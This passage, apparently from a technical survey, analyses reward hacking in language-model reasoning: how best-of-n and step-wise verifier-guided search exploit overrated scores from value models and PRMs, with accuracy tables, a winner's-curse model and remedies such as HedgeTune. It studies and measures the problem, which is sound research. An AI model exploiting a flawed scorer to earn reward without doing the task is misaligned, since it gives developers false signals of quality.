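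In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, neither a model's training loss nor its training accuracy at ranking preference pairs reliably predicted its win rate. The problem also arises outside preference learning, as the collapse of Oh and colleagues' long offline run in mathematics showed.

### Searching too hard

Search can exploit the value model even though the language model stays fixed. Choosing the highest-scoring of many answers favours those whose scores are too high, an effect known from auctions as the winner's curse. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) analyses this effect for best-of-n, where n is the number of answers sampled.

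Suppose an answer's chance of being correct equals its percentile by score, so that an answer at the 80th percentile is correct 80% of the time, except that the top 1% are all exploits. The accuracy of best-of-n is then n/(n + 1) · 0.99ⁿ⁺¹:

| Answers sampled | 1 | 4 | 9 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49% | 76% | 81% | 79% | 51% | 8% |

Khalaf and colleagues call the peak the *hacking threshold*. They state a theorem that, for any bounded measure of quality, true quality has at most one turning point as n grows. This is too strong, because accuracy can turn more than once. If only the answers scoring between the 50th and 80th percentiles and those above the 99th are correct, accuracy is 31% with one answer, 42% with three, 18% with fifteen and 63% with a hundred. The conclusion does hold when quality rises with the score up to some point and falls after it, as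 in the table.

The proposed remedy, HedgeTune, estimates the threshold from answers whose score and true quality are both known. A developer can also select an answer at random, with higher-scoring answers more likely to be chosen. Another variant draws n at random. When scores are uniformly distributed, this variant comes very close to the best KL-penalised policy for the same scorer, so search and training can exploit the scorer in nearly the same ways.

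Best-of-n, however, can make an answer at most n times as likely as before. An exploit that the model writes once in a million attempts has at most about a 0.1% chance of being chosen from 1,024 answers. This may explain why PURE's PRM worked well for choosing answers but failed in training, where repeated updates can keep raising an exploit's probability.

Searching step by step loosens the limit, because choosing one of eight candidates at each of ten steps can make a solution up to 8¹⁰, or about a billion, times as likely. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025; not the B-Coder team) tested this kind of search with two scorers, a value model trained on the final results of recorded solutions and a PRM trained on step labels. It compared the search with independent sampling by the share of problems with at least one correct finished solution.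 The table gives the difference in percentage points for DeepSeekMath 7B on MATH, where Level 5 is the hardest. In the last column, the training data contained no Level 5 problems.

| Scorer and number of finished solutions | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 | Level 5, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value model, 1 | +11.6 | +21.3 | +7.0 | +1.2 |
| Value model, 32 | −3.1 | −15.6 | −23.9 | −32.8 |
| PRM, 1 | +8.5 | +12.1 | +2.5 | +5.0 |
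| PRM, 32 | −11.6 | −42.5 | −37.8 | −39.1 |

With 32 solutions, search fell behind even though it generated about eight candidate steps for each one it kept. Part of the loss comes from reduced variety, because solutions that share an opening often share its mistakes. Runs that kept the number of finished solutions at eight and increased only the number of candidates give better evidence of overrated steps, because the extra candidates did not improve the results and sometimes made them worse. In 77% to 89% of the value model's failed searches, the search had at some point discarded every partial solution that could still have led to the right answer.

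Yu and colleagues tested two remedies on single rounds of selection. Choosing candidates at random, with probabilities based on their scores, raised the share of rounds that kept a workable partial solution by 1.6 to 11.8 percentage points. Completing each candidate once and scoring only the finished solution raised that share by 1.7 to 6.0 points. They did not report whether either remedy improved full searches.

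Value-Guided Search limits the damage from exploiting learned values by choosing between candidates less often. When the budget is eight and there are four blocks, it can make a given solution at most 64 times as likely to reach the final vote. Even so, Wang and colleagues found that it did worse than plain voting on AIME 2025 with the 14B generator.

### How exposed each arrangement is

| Arrangement | Can a wrong answer score higher than a correct one? | How an exploit spreads | Evidence |
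|---|---|---|---|
| Online, summed step scores | Yes, by adding steps | Each update puts more of it into later batches | Accuracy of 11.2%, compared with 30.6% for correct answers only |
| Online, 0-or-1 check | No, but it can score the same | As above, especially if it works on many problems | Stable at about 15% of rewarded programs in one study; up to about 60% of answers in another |
| Offline values, 0-or-1 labels | Not among recorded traces, if the labels are right | Through recorded examples and generalisation to unscored text | No direct test; offline preference training declined on summaries |
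| Search with a value model | Yes, up to the model's highest score | Through repeated selection, within one query | Up to 33 points behind independent sampling with 32 solutions |

When developers combine these arrangements, the solutions a value model rates highest can become training data. Without a further check, the language model learns the value model's mistakes, which then affect every later query. If an answer checker labels the solutions first, as in Q♯, the overrated ones become useful examples of failure. Cheng and colleagues likewise recommend retraining the PRM as the policy changes. Both approaches need new traces, so a developer with only a fixed data set can't use them.
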